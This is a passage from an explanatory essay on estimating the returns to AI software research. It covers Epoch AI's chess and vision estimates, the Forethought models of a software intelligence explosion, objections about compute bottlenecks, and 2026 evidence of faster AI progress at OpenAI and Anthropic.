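This matters for r because such gains can continue without new research. Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer, while training budgets kept growing about fourfold a year. Efficiency would still have risen every year relative to the LSTM, but not relative to the first Transformers. A growth-rate ratio based on the LSTM would count gains from spending as gains from research, even though they would end if the hardware stayed fixed.

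*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence for this dependence on scale as conclusive, but offers another explanation for the dependence. Researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. With a fixed stock of computers, they might look for other kinds of improvement, and the past record is little help in predicting how many they would find. Epoch AI's essay is more cautious about the evidence. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the main conclusion concerns models trained with about 10²³. Ho nevertheless argues that estimates of r overstate the returns to research if they ignore growing budgets.

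Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has mattered far more than most recent changes in algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a direct test that combined typical training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The test used small models, which may benefit more from carefully selected text than large ones do.

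Progress that comes from data could still accelerate, since automated researchers could also test which datasets work best. But a count of authors leaves out much of the effort behind that progress, such as the work of companies that produce training data.

Better data probably explains less of the progress in vision. ResNeXt-101, a later network than AlexNet, used no more training data, and Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 71 percent of the gain in accuracy between the two to algorithms. Dependence on scale is harder to rule out. They cite an experiment in which a miniature version of a modern vision design did poorly when limited to the computation available to a network from 1989. But their equation treats each year's progress as equally valuable at every scale, so it cannot separate the effect of new ideas from that of larger budgets. If larger budgets produced a third of the measured doublings,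 the growth-rate ratio for vision would fall from 1.45 to just under one.

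## How Eth, Davidson and Houlden use the estimates

The vision estimate is the main empirical input to two Forethought reports on whether automated research would set off a software intelligence explosion. In the first, from March 2025, Eth and Davidson suppose that AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can run many copies on the same machines. They estimated that the number was probably hundreds of thousands for a 2025 system, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. They acknowledge that the first fully automated researchers might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

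The extra labour from automation would speed up research once. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. This was a compromise between a doubling time of eight months for the efficiency of training language models and about four months for the falling cost of running them. They guessed that automation would shorten the doubling time to a month or two. Whether it then keeps getting shorter depends on r, the returns to software research.

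### Raising and lowering r

Eth and Davidson give the vision figure of 1.4 more weight than the chess figure of 0.8, because modern AI relies on deep learning and, they say, the chess programs Epoch AI studied do not. That is only partly true, since the largest jump in Stockfish's record came from a neural network. The chess series also measures runtime efficiency, which the feedback model requires. Their other evidence is weaker. Across many families of algorithms, median efficiency rose by 28 percent a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent, which gives a ratio of four. They advise particular caution about this estimate. They also mention a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI that put r for language models as high as for vision, or higher.

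They then raise r for two kinds of progress that the vision data leave out. The first is post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had informally estimated that post-training gains were equivalent to a threefold increase in training compute each year, about as much as the gains from better training algorithms. Eth and Davidson infer that r could be up to twice as high. This inference counts the additional progress but not the additional research behind it, so it holds only if effort on post-training grew no faster than effort on the rest. It probably did grow faster, because the field is so young. The second kind of progress is new abilities that earlier systems lacked altogether. Including these could also raise r by up to a factor of two, though Eth and Davidson have no direct measurement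 of the effect. With both adjustments, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

Finally, they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would no longer grow. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1. The starting figure comes from data, but most of the adjustments to it rest on their judgement. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

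Two further premises concern how long an explosion could last. Training each new generation of AI might take months, but a laboratory could use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. r must eventually fall to zero, since no program can improve without limit on the same machine, but Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be just above the level of the first automated researchers.

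### Ten doublings at different values of r

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes one month. Under the Jones law, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, and ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The table compares the chess and vision values of r, first with λ = 1 and then with λ = 0.392, the value Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish.

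| r | λ | Ten doublings take | The tenth takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.825 | 1 | 21 months | 3.8 months |
| 0.825 | 0.392 | 13 months | 1.7 months |
| 1.4 | 0.392 | 7 months | 15 days |
| 1.4 | 1 | 5 months | 5 days |

With Stockfish's own exponents, progress slows at every step but still produces a thousandfold gain in little more than a year. A low λ brings the cases of r = 0.8 and r = 1.4 closer together, because extra researchers speed up progress less when r is high, and lacking them slows it less when r is low. The two cases therefore differ by only months over the first ten doublings, but the gap grows quickly afterwards. With an r of 1.4 and a λ of 1, all the remaining doublings would take less than a month in total if progress met no limit.

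Eth and Davidson make the same point using an r of 0.7. At that value, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the recent yearly progress of leading AI systems from software and hardware combined.

The assumption that the first doubling takes one month matters at least as much as r. Eth and Davidson chose it mainly for illustration. If the first doubling took six months instead, every duration in the table would be six times as long, and ten doublings with Stockfish's exponents would take more than six years.

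### A model with a starting speed and a ceiling

The second report treats the starting speed as a separate unknown. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, splits research effort into labour, L, and experiment compute, C:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ (L^α C^(1−α))^λ A^(−β)

The exponent α (alpha) is the weight of labour in research. AI does all the research, so L grows in proportion to A, while C stays fixed. Only the labour part of effort can grow, so the returns that matter are αλ/β instead of λ/β. The threshold is still one. The median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2.

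Davidson and Houlden did not estimate these exponents separately. They reached 1.2 by adjusting the vision figure in five steps, and did not use the chess figure.

| Step | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's vision estimate | 1.4 | Growth in training efficiency and in authors |
| Better training also brings new abilities | 2.8 | Small machine learning experiments (a factor of 1.7) and studies of human productivity (2.5) |
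| Post-training gains | 4 | Judgement |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design for | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times, 9 and 16 months |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 | Assumed distance to the limits of software |

The fifth row is meant to address the concern that some past gains came from adapting methods to ever larger amounts of compute. Davidson and Houlden take OpenAI's 16-month figure for vision, which tracks a fixed level of accuracy, as a measure of progress that excludes gains from larger scale.

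The result depends heavily on the first adjustment. As a check, they estimate r from runtime efficiency alone, leaving out new abilities, and get about 1 to 2. But that check omits the last three steps in the table, which together reduce r by 70 percent and would bring it down to 0.3 to 0.6. A value above one therefore depends on how much a more capable model adds to research, which is the hardest of these quantities to measure.

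Davidson and Houlden give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal proportional steps. This puts about 58 percent of the probability above one, which is why they say progress would probably accelerate at first.

They base the ceiling on a comparison with human learning. They assume that training the first automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, against an estimated 10²⁴ for a lifetime of human learning, so matching human learning would allow a 10,000-fold gain. Better data and better learning algorithms might add another four to ten orders of magnitude. Allowing for uncertainty in the first comparison, they place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. A run that starts with r at 1.2 stops accelerating a sixth of the way to the ceiling on a logarithmic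 scale.

To set the starting speed of software progress, Eth, Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as the researcher and thinks 30 times as fast. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic calculation suggested that software would then progress 10 to 28 times faster than in recent years. They chose a lower median of 8, within a range from 2 to 32.

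Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so at their median inputs, software progress at eight times the old pace yields four years' worth of total AI progress in a year, even if it never accelerates. From thousands of simulated runs, they estimate a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of progress would occur within one year, and about 20 percent for more than ten years. The 60 percent figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up, and exceeding ten years also requires a high r and a distant ceiling. They ask readers to take no more than one significant figure seriously.

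### Experiments on fixed hardware

Every estimate of r is based on past gains made while researchers were getting more computing power for their experiments. Epoch AI attached this caveat to its own figures, and Davidson calls it one of the strongest objections in a Forethought research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

In the equation above, if labour and experiment compute have equal weight and grew equally fast, the growth-rate ratio is twice the r that would apply on fixed hardware. The error may be larger for vision. The number of authors grew at 0.64 a year in log terms, while the computation used to train the largest AI systems grew about fourfold a year, or 1.39. If experiment compute in vision grew as fast, r on fixed hardware would be about 0.46 before any of the upward adjustments. Experiment compute surely grew more slowly for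 most vision researchers, but nobody has measured it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in AI research, which cuts the returns to about a third of their estimated value and puts them below one.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the chess and vision estimates, pressed the objection in *AGI is still 30 years away*, an April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that even if thinking were the only input to research, the estimates would be consistent with either acceleration or ordinary exponential growth. He then gave reasons to think experiments matter a great deal. Traditional software has improved by about 30 percent a year, close to the pace of hardware, and progress in AI software sped up in the same years as spending on compute. Important new methods tend to come from laboratories with many processors rather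 than from universities. Several of the best-known methods, including the Transformer, made better use of hardware.

Patel answered that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Ege Erdil, another co-author, replied that this is compatible with the objection. If research needs both good ideas and compute, a shortage of either can hold it back, and a lab that wastes its compute will lose to one that does not.

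How much the objection matters depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is one in Davidson and Houlden's equation. At that value, more labour always helps, though by less than it would if compute grew too. If the elasticity is below one, the two inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of computers caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Efficiency gains would then slow for any positive β, even if λ/β were well above one.

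*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted strongly towards it. This suggests an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily. But models also grew, so an experiment at the scale of the latest model became more expensive. Counting compute in experiments of that size gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which neither input can replace the other. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. The data were also patchy. For research compute, for instance, the study applied one reported ratio for OpenAI to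 all four companies in every year.

Davidson's main reply, which he makes with Houlden, is that this growth has not let researchers run more of the most important experiments each year. They argue that these experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model, and that leading models have grown along with the hardware. Software has improved anyway. The past estimate of r needs no correction if the number of useful experiments never grew, and should be halved if it grew as fast as labour. The cut from 4 to 3 in the table corresponds to the number of experiments growing a third as fast as labour.

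But this reply makes the elasticity of one harder to defend, because if large experiments are what matter, labour is less likely to replace them.

Eth and Davidson also point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Halving the compute needed for training lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so both inputs can grow on fixed hardware. But the adjustment from 1.4 to 2.8 assumes that the laboratory uses the saved compute to train a more capable model, in which case it can't also use that compute to run more experiments.

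Davidson and Houlden add that post-training work depends less on large experiments, and they cite interviews in which AI researchers expected a tenfold cut in compute to slow them by 40 percent. The median values in their own model imply a slightly larger slowdown of 50 percent. Erdil objected to answers of this kind because one person who loses compute still learns from colleagues and competitors who have kept theirs, and nobody has seen what would happen if the whole industry had 30 times less compute.

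### The pace of AI research in 2026

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI progress had sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

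A sevenfold change in the slope of loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in the growth of A, because loss also falls when a company spends more on training. Converting loss into efficiency requires knowing how much computation each model used and how much an older method would have needed for the same result. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

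The bend in the line could also have arisen without feedback from AI. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around the bend as two years of research arriving at once. A backlog of human work, followed by several larger training runs, could produce the same pattern. Larger training budgets seem less important at Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and says that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which supports Besiroglu's side of the argument about experiments.

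Anthropic has a policy threshold for AI that doubles the pace of capabilities progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR investigation inside the company that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI caused the speedup. The pace of progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, and the cause could be the same as at OpenAI, large-scale reinforcement learning.

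Even if AI assistance caused all of the acceleration, the size of the acceleration would not be enough to determine r. Adding many artificial researchers speeds up progress at first whether r is 0.5 or 2, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. Estimating r also requires a measure of how much effort increased, which has become harder to define. Anthropic reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. Any ratio with effort in the denominator will differ greatly depending on whether effort has risen eightfold or twofold.

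The most informative data would come from research groups whose labour grew while their experiment compute did not. Besiroglu said in 2025 that some laboratories already give their pretraining teams different amounts of staff and compute, and he asked them to publish the results. He doubted that even these results would settle the question, because companies rarely let labour and compute get as far out of balance as full automation would.
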